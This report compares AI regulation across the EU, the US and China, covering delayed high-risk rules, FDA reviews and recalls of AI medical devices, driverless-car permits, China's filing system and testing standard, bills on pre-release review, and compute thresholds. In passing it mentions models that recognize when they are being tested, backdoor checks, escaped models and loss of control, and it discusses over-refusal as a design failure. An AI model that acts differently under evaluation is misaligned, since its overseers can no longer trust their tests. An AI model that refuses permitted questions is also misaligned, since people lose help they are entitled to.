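Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

The main reason was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" data but doesn't specify how many disabled applicants would be enough. European standards organisations are supposed to supply these details, and the law presumes that a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard meets the requirements that standard covers. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite the late standards and countries' delays in appointing authorities and setting up conformity assessment.

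These delays reinforced one another. Without standards, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body to assess it. A national authority must designate each notified body, but many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Armangau quotes Hanane Taidi, head of the assessment industry's trade body, as saying the system couldn't fully function until these structures were in place.

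The case for delay is therefore strong for biometric systems and medical devices. It is weaker for hiring tools, which vendors can assess themselves without a notified body or a harmonised standard. Without a delay, these vendors would have had to guess what an authority would accept. That is a real burden, but companies often have to interpret a new law before detailed guidance exists.

Consumer groups objected when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to digital law. Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC described the package as deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of Big Tech. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch warned that people could be refused loans without knowing that a biased model was the reason. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply in the meantime, but they rarely give applicants the test results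 they need to prove a case.

The delay will also matter after 2027 because, under the Omnibus, systems already on the market when the rules start need to comply only if their design changes significantly. If the vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without completing the steps above. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The rule gives vendors a reason not to improve old tools, though most AI products change often, so many will lose this protection fairly soon.

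The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers grant another extension.

### How the United States reviews AI medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize many medical devices before companies can sell them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, describe three routes:

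- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices and demands the most evidence of safety and effectiveness.
- **De Novo** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.
- **510(k) clearance** requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

The vast majority of AI devices use the 510(k) route, which saves time when a product is a small variation on a proven one. But the earlier device may have had little clinical testing, and may have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. Small losses in accuracy can also add up. If each new scan reader missed one more tumour in 100 than the device before it, the fifth new device would miss five more in 100 than the original, even though each comparison looked close. The exemption from outside evaluation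 in the EU's code of practice for frontier models carries the same risk.

The FDA can also approve changes in advance. A company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of a tool that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and require the retrained version to still find at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need a new review. The EU has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale.

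Evidence that AI medical devices help patients is scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to registered clinical trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied largely on trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries, so it probably missed some studies. Not every device needs such a trial, since software that measures organ size can be useful if it is accurate.

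Even studies of accuracy are often missing or weak. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that half the devices had a reported clinical performance study at the time of authorization, while a quarter were explicitly reported to have none. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomized trials.

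### What the recalls show

A more direct test of the FDA's review is how often devices are recalled afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 events.

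Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, and about 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year after clearance. The share of early recalls is somewhat inflated because many of the devices had not been on the market long enough to have a late one.

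Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly, but their data can't show this. Large companies also tend to sell more units, so users have more chances to find a fault. The study relied on public validation reports and left out software fixes that companies had not labelled as recalls.

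A newer study by a different group, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is less conclusive. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, and 43 of them were recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

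Ren and colleagues estimated that missing study information raised the rate of recall by 39%, after adjusting for whether a device included hardware and for other differences. The 95% interval ran from a rate 16% lower to one 3.5 times as high, so the data are compatible with no effect. Without adjustment, devices that lack a study appear three times as likely to be faulty. The adjustment for hardware matters because devices that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often (12.1%) than software alone (2.1%), and a hardware fault such as a broken cable is little evidence of an algorithm's quality.

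The two studies also covered largely the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other. Together they give moderate support to requiring clinical tests before sale. Lee and colleagues propose instead granting a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirming data. This seems particularly suitable for AI, because a useful device could reach patients early and the company would still have a strong reason to finish the research.

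### Driverless cars in California

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. Approval is also limited to particular areas and driving conditions. To charge passengers, a company needs further permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

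California can withdraw permits for driverless cars. In October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of the company's cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

California has treated Waymo, Google's sister company, more selectively. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix yet (Carscoops,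 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for this to be strong evidence. Fatal crashes are too rare for a precise comparison, since American drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles, and only about three would be expected in 270 million. An excellent overall record can also hide a specific weakness, such as mishandling closed roads. California removed the cars from the roads where that problem had appeared and let them continue elsewhere, which fits this evidence fairly well.

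### Testing by US federal agencies

The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires federal agencies to test the "high-impact" AI they use. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can run test cases through the system and study the outputs. The memorandum also requires agencies to maintain human oversight, keep monitoring the system, and stop using it if it doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, so an agency can exempt its own systems from testing.

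### Why general models fit poorly

All these checks depend on a description of the system's job. Software that reads scans has to find tumours in certain patients, and a Waymo car has to drive on certain roads. A general assistant can mark essays, rank applicants and assess loans, so no single test group or pass mark fits all its uses.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Most providers will probably try to exclude high-risk uses, because otherwise they would need suitable evidence about job applicants, pupils, borrowers and others.

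Suppose an employer sets up the assistant to rank applicants anyway. This changes the assistant's intended purpose, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original developer normally has to share documents and give access for tests, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its assistant into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer would have to vouch for a model whose training data it can't inspect. That may discourage careful employers, and careless ones may not realize that they have become providers.

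Rules based on intended purpose also miss the most serious dangers of frontier models, because no company sells a model for making biological weapons. One rule in the Omnibus avoids this problem. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned the sale of AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write similar rules for other dangerous outputs, but officials can recognize a forbidden image much more easily than they can tell whether a biology answer would help someone make a weapon.

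Some methods would transfer more easily. A frontier developer could agree in advance which updates need only automated tests and which need new outside evaluators, much as medical device makers do with the FDA. It could also widen access in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but an authority rather than the company would decide when each stage begins. Confining a model to defensive hacking would be much harder than keeping a Waymo car off freeways. California can see where the car is driving, but a defender and an attacker may ask the model to find the same flaw.

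## Should developers need permission to release a model?

The maker of a new medical device often needs a regulator's approval before selling it in the United States. No American or European law requires a company to get such approval before releasing a frontier model. Such a requirement is called prior approval, or licensing. Tests and audits can't replace it because, as Saparning argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), they describe a system but don't determine whether it may operate. A licensing authority can grant permission, attach conditions to it, refuse it, or withdraw it later.

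People often confuse prior approval with weaker rules. A good test is whether a developer can release the model if the authority never replies; under prior approval, it can't.

| Rule | What the developer does before release | If the authority never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the authority | It can release the model |
| Registration | Supplies details and gets onto a register | It has to wait, but officials mainly check that the details are complete |
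| Power to block | Nothing | It can release the model |
| Prior approval | Applies and waits for a decision | It can't release the model |

The EU's rule that developers must report a model that will pass the compute threshold is a notification rule. The US government used a power to block in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

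### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring permission for general-purpose AI. Since August 2023, a company has had to assess a public generative AI service and file it with regulators if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning it could influence what people think or bring them together to act. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people could plausibly do both.

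The test of public influence is older than ChatGPT. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces it to March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next short video. Regulators extended it to synthetic media in January 2023. They built the system to control what the public sees, and that purpose still shapes what officials test.

A company that offers a model's abilities to the public applies through its local cyberspace office and completes its filing with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose app only calls a model that has already been filed registers the app locally instead. Apps must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

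The totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
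| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings in China grew by 66% in ten months and local registrations by 120%. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures count services and apps, not models or companies.

It is debatable whether China's filing requirement amounts to prior approval. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) classifies it as a business registration requirement. But officials in Beijing said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), and simple registration would not take that long. Regulators also ran a national campaign against unfiled models in 2025, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports. For a company that wants to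 launch a chatbot, filing probably feels much like applying for a licence.

The regulator's announcements list completed filings but not refusals, so outsiders can't tell how many services it rejected or how many companies fixed serious problems to complete their filings.

### The national testing standard

China has set numerical pass marks, which the EU and California have avoided. The marks are in a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 and supports the filing process. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation of the standard by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

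The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

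The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and has to update it every month. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The standard's reference method then has three tests:

- People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of answers must be free of all 31 risks.
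- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more forbidden questions.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more permitted questions. These include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refuses to discuss politics at all should fail.

The last test is a good idea because a rule that punishes only harmful answers rewards models that refuse too much. A company that scores 89% also knows it has failed, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "adequate" security or an "acceptable" risk.

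But because both tests average across all risks, a model can pass them while failing every question about one risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, and a model answers all 50 with propaganda but makes no other mistakes. It scores 97.5% on the main test. If 20 of the 500 forbidden questions are about terrorism, also the minimum, and the model answers all 20, it still refuses 96% and will usually pass that test as well. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this.

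The 31 risks don't include loss of human control, and none mentions biological weapons or hacking by name. The entries on terrorism and national security might cover an answer that helped someone make a weapon. But officials who read a chatbot's answers won't learn whether it can break into a hardened browser, as OpenAI's Astra did. The standard does require companies to check models for backdoors and to assess them again after important updates. CSET questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

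### What changed in China in 2026

The filing system now covers AI that runs on a phone. Seven such services completed filing in July and August, and three more in September and October. The standard has special rules for them because the company can't monitor every conversation on its own servers. For instance, the phone must screen the model's output and fetch new security settings when it goes online.

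China's rules for AI companions took effect on July 15. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they ban systems from encouraging suicide, fostering emotional dependence that distorts real relationships, or manipulating users' feelings to make them act irrationally. The September and October list of completed filings includes one of these human-like services, which may be the first. American frontier AI laws don't cover such harms.

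China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since the start of the year, added AI supervision and tied penalties to the severity of a violation's effects, as Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* explains. In July, regulators reported that the first phase of a new campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The country's planning agency also said it would speed up work on a general AI law, but Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) notes that China still had none in early December.

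### Two American bills

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would test the models with attacks at least as skilful as those that could be expected from real adversaries, and give each developer a report on the risks.

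The bill would bar developers from releasing a model, even as free open-source software, unless they complied with the testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million per day. But a company that cooperated fully could apparently still release its model after an alarming report, because the bill doesn't clearly give officials the power to refuse. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing.

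The American AI Security Act comes closer to prior approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that it would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department writes rules that define which models the law covers.
2. Before releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about its training, safety tests and planned use.
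3. The NSA has 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if needed.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway.

For the models it covers, the bill would replace the voluntary approach of the June executive order. Its final step makes it a hybrid, because officials can hold up a release by objecting in time, but if they don't, the developer may release the model.

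Congress has passed neither bill. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The Senate talks and the power to block

Senate leaders discussed a different approach in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

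Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz held the talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By September 29 the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In November, Cruz was hoping for a deal on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

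Two other proposals would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to get permission first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give this power only to a federal judge in Washington, acting at the Commerce Department's request. The judge could suspend a model only if there were an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The draft bars other officials from suspending models, which would presumably prevent export controls like those imposed in June.

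Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the chances of some law passing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author. But President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would need to join every Democrat. On December 4, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no clear consensus on the main ideas for a law.

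### The argument for approval

The case for requiring approval before release depends on four claims, each of which opponents dispute: a released model could do severe harm, a review could detect the danger, nobody could undo the harm, and the state could review models competently and in time.

**Severe harm is possible.** Models have shown dangerous abilities in tests, such as the attacks that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical for hacking. A criminal with the same abilities could do enormous damage. Supporters of requiring permission also often quote experts, including developers themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette. Sceptics can fairly answer that these are guesses, and that they concern AI in general rather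 than the next release. The test results are better evidence. They make severe harm believable, although they don't provide a reliable estimate of its probability.

Outside experts can find weaknesses that a company has missed. UK AISI found more than a dozen in OpenAI's safeguards in a single summer. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Daniel Ho of Stanford warns that testing before release cannot identify every risk, and wants developers to report harmful incidents afterwards as well. Models that recognize when they are being tested strengthen this objection. Even so, a review that catches half of all serious flaws could be very valuable, though official approval could make the public too confident that a model is safe.

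**Nobody can undo the harm.** Switching off a dangerous model may come too late. It doesn't bring back patients who died during an attack on a hospital, or erase a weapon design that someone has already copied. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models in June. If that were enough, a power to block would give most of the protection of licensing without delaying every harmless release. The claim that harm can't be undone is much stronger for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, and for biological weapons than for fraud or bad medical advice.

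**The state can review competently and in time.** This is currently the weakest of the four. CAISI is small and its leadership keeps changing. The NSA has far more resources and knows a great deal about hacking, but biology is outside its usual work.

The number of reviews could also be a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each made two major releases between September and November. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, the NSA would have 30 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, two or three would be under way at any time (30 × 30/365 ≈ 2.5), or about five if the NSA always used the extension. That seems manageable for a well-funded agency, but CAISI has worked more slowly so far.

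The deadline in the American AI Security Act protects developers from an agency that never decides. It also means an overloaded agency would let models through because it ran out of time, and these could easily include the complicated ones that most need attention. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish how often it misses the deadline, and by funding it from fees on developers.

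### When is a review worth the delay?

A simple calculation shows how the four claims fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that the review finds the flaw and the developer fixes it, and *L* the loss if the model goes out with the flaw. Let *c* be the cost of each day's delay and *t* the number of days. The review is worth its delay when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *t*

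Suppose the chance of a disaster (*p*) is 1%, the chance that a review prevents it (*d*) is 50%, the loss (*L*) is $20 billion, and each day of delay costs $5 million. The expected benefit of a review is 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 million. A 30-day review costs $150 million, which is more than the benefit. Over 100 releases, one disaster would be expected, and the country would spend $15 billion on delay for a 50% chance of stopping it. If the loss were $100 billion, the expected benefit would be $500 million per review, more than three times the cost.

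All these figures are illustrative. Changing them one or two at a time shows which matter most.

| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Cost of delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion loss, 30 days | $100 million | $150 million | No |
| $100 billion loss, 30 days | $500 million | $150 million | Yes |
| $100 billion loss, 60 days | $500 million | $300 million | Yes |
| $100 billion loss, but only a 0.1% chance of a flaw | $50 million | $150 million | No |
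| $100 billion loss, but the review catches only 10% of flaws | $100 million | $150 million | No |
| $20 billion loss, but the review adds only 10 days | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

With the original probabilities, a 30-day review breaks even if the worst loss would be $30 billion. Doubling the review time only doubles this figure, but informed people can easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of a serious flaw (*p*) or the size of the worst loss (*L*). Most of the disagreement over licensing is therefore about these two estimates, even when it appears to be about administrative burden.

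The value of *d* is also easy to overstate, because it should count only flaws that would otherwise have reached the public, not those the developer's own testers would have found without the government's review.

The last row of the table suggests that the review would delay the release by fewer days if the NSA started while the company was still running its own tests. The NSA would still need some time with the final version.

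Another improvement is to review fewer models. Suppose a quick test could identify the tenth of releases that pose all the danger. The chance of a serious flaw among them would be 10% instead of 1%, and each review would be worth $1 billion even with a $20 billion loss. No quick test is that good, but even a rough one would help. A threshold based on what a model can do would probably sort releases better than the compute threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The bill's threshold would also be slow to update because only Congress could approve a new definition.

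Each day of delay loses the developer sales and also keeps customers from using a better model, which some of them would have used to fix security holes. Some people think delay is useful in itself. Amodei argued in September that slowing down by a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models more reliably do what people intend, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. His argument supports slowing development, which a 30-day wait before release wouldn't do, because the company could keep training its next model in the meantime.

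### Would large firms capture the system?

Companies that need a regulator's permission have a strong reason to influence the regulator. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. There are already signs of such influence. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard, which covers their services. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would set a high bar for suspending models like its own.

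Licensing can also protect large firms from new competitors. OpenAI has enough money to wait 30 days for the NSA, but a start-up with four months of cash would spend a quarter of it waiting.

The usual reply to concerns about start-ups is that a high threshold would exempt them, since few can afford to train a frontier model. They would be exempt only while the threshold stayed high, and a start-up that did reach the frontier would still face the full burden. Excluding companies from the drafting would limit their influence but produce worse tests, because companies know things that officials don't. It makes more sense to let them advise and to require the agency to publish its criteria and its reasons for each decision, with secret details removed.

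Politicians could misuse the power to refuse permission, too. China's list of risks shows how a safety review can also test for political loyalty. An American administration could likewise find problems with the models of a company it disliked, and this year the government was in court with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons. The American AI Security Act partly guards against such misuse by limiting the review to cyberattacks and weapons and setting a deadline. A quick appeal to a court, as discussed in the Senate talks, would be a sensible addition.

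### Foreign competition

President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and objects to anything that might hinder the industry. Thune believes Congress can guard against the gravest threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead in AI.

A fixed delay sets a company back less in a race than people might expect. A 30-day wait makes every release 30 days late, but the delays don't add up as long as the company can work on its next model while it waits. A rival that was six months behind and didn't have to wait would be five months behind, and would still be five months behind three years later. The company could lose more ground if it needs sales or users' feedback to build its next model. It would lose much more if an agency often took six months instead of one.

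China reviews AI services before launch, and its industry has still added almost 500 filed services this year, which is mildly reassuring. But Chinese officials mostly check what a chatbot will write, so China's experience is weak evidence of how a demanding test for weapons or hacking abilities would affect the best developers.

### Open-weight models

Prior approval is most useful when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because blocking a release achieves almost nothing once people have downloaded copies. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards, so a licence for open weights should depend on what the model can do without safeguards, while a licence for a hosted service could take its filters into account.

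Supporters of open models reply that outside researchers need the weights to study how models fail, and that small firms and poorer countries rely on free models. These are good reasons to exempt weaker models. They are much less persuasive for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software, because vetted researchers could study it under controlled access.

The harder objection is that developers in other countries can publish weights too, and an American licence wouldn't stop them. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal devices, but a criminal could still download one and use it to attack a hospital. China's filing system doesn't seem to cover such releases either, since its standard applies to services offered to the public, and a file of weights isn't obviously a service. If a foreign developer publishes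 an equally capable model six months after an American one is ready, American licensing will have delayed the danger by six months. That delay could still help a lot if hospitals and software makers get early access to the American model and use the time to fix the flaws it finds.

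## Which systems and risks does each approach cover?

Whether a rule covers a model may depend on the computing power used to train it, the developer's revenue, the model's abilities, or what people use it for. Voluntary approaches cover a model only if the company agrees.

The table compares the approaches. Kodama and Chen give the compute and revenue thresholds and the risks that California names. The row on full audits describes a proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

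| Approach | Trigger | Main risks named | Stage | Foreign developers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Capability, as the company measures it | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated AI research | Mostly release; some cover development | Only companies that write one | Yes, if the company publishes weights |
| Government institutes | Developer's agreement | Weapons, hacking, weak safeguards | Before and after release | If they agree | Anyone can test them once they are public |
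| US order of June 2026 | Score on a secret hacking test | Hacking | Before trusted partners get access | If they volunteer | If the developer volunteers |
| White House accord | Signature | Hacking, biology, chemistry | Training and use | No; six American signatories | Signatories' models only |
| Full outside audits (proposed) | Performance within a year of the best models | Misuse, unintended behaviour, theft, social harms | Whole company, including internal use | By contract or law | The developer's practices, not other people's copies |
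| EU rules for the most capable models | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Development onwards, if the model reaches the EU market | Yes, if available in the EU | Yes |
| California (New York and Illinois are similar) | 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Release and internal use | No exemption, but harder to reach | Yes |
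| South Korea | Very large training compute | Risks throughout the system's life | Whole life | Yes, if they affect Korean users | No separate rule |
| China's filing system | Public service that could influence opinion | 31 risks, mainly political content, discrimination and violations of rights | Before launch | If they serve the Chinese public | Services built on them |
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Use, such as hiring | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Before sale and during use | Yes, if sold or used in the EU | Tools built on them |
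| US medical-device review | Medical use | Patient safety, effectiveness | Before sale | Yes, if sold in the US | Devices built on them |
| New York City's hiring law | Use in hiring | Bias | Before an employer uses the tool | Binds the employer | Tools built on them |
| American bills on review before release (not law) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a definition the Commerce Department would write | Hacking, weapons | Before release | Only if US authorities can reach them | Yes, in at least one bill |

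Most laws reach foreign developers by controlling access to a market. *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the AI Office can act against any provider that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, and can restrict its access to the market. This is a serious threat to a company with European customers, but it would have little effect on an anonymous group that posts model weights online and sells nothing.

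### One model, several sets of rules

Suppose a San Francisco company with $200 million in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. A Berlin software firm later turns the model into a tool for ranking job applicants and sells it to employers in Paris and New York City.

The EU's rules are the first to affect the San Francisco company, because its model passes their threshold one-fifth of the way through training. The company has to notify the Commission, possibly before training starts. The AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork unless their models count as posing systemic risk. The company could still ask for an exemption, which gets easier to justify as other developers' models improve.

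California's law doesn't apply, because the model used only half the compute set as the law's threshold. If the company had used more than twice as much, it would have had to report critical incidents and publish a high-level transparency report (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). It would still have been exempt from publishing a safety framework because of its revenue. EU officials may therefore know much more about this Californian model than California's own officials do.

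| Step | Who has duties | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | San Francisco developer | EU notification; nothing under California's frontier law |
| Publishing the weights | San Francisco developer | EU duties to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents; US government testing only by agreement |
| Selling the hiring tool in the EU before December 2, 2027 | Berlin firm | Discrimination and data-protection law, but not the high-risk AI rules |
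| Selling a new or redesigned tool from that date | Berlin firm | Self-assessment, registration and CE mark |
| Using that tool in Paris | Employer | Oversight by a competent person, and notice to applicants |
| Using the tool in New York City | Employer | Independent bias audit within the past year, already required |
| Offering a chatbot built on the model to the Chinese public | Company offering it | Filing before launch, if the chatbot could influence opinion |

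The developer and the Berlin firm test for different things. The developer's tests might show that its model can't help make a weapon, but not how it ranks disabled applicants. The Berlin firm can test the rankings but may know little about the data used to produce them.

If the Berlin firm suspects the developer has broken its duties, it can complain to the Commission. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the firm must identify itself, make a reasoned case and attach evidence where it can. This channel is useful, but a firm that lacks information about a model will often lack evidence against its developer.

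### What compute thresholds get right

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts. For an ordinary language model, it is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. With 400 billion weights and 21 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁵.

No test of a model's capabilities gives an answer this early. Defenders of compute thresholds also point out that compute is hard to dispute and leaves evidence, such as chips, electricity bills and cloud contracts. Most small companies can tell at once that they are exempt. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, so a threshold covers roughly the right developers.

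The link between compute and capability weakens as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need half as much next year, which is below California's threshold. It would fall below the EU's threshold after log₂(10) years, or about 3.3. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but they would then also cover many models that are weak by the standards of the time.

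Computation at the time of use is even harder to include. A model of the size above needs about 2 × *N* operations to produce one token, so reasoning for a billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That much reasoning could make a large difference to a difficult hacking task, but it is less than 0.002% of the training total, so adding it to the total wouldn't help. The developer also can't know in advance how much computation an attacker will buy.

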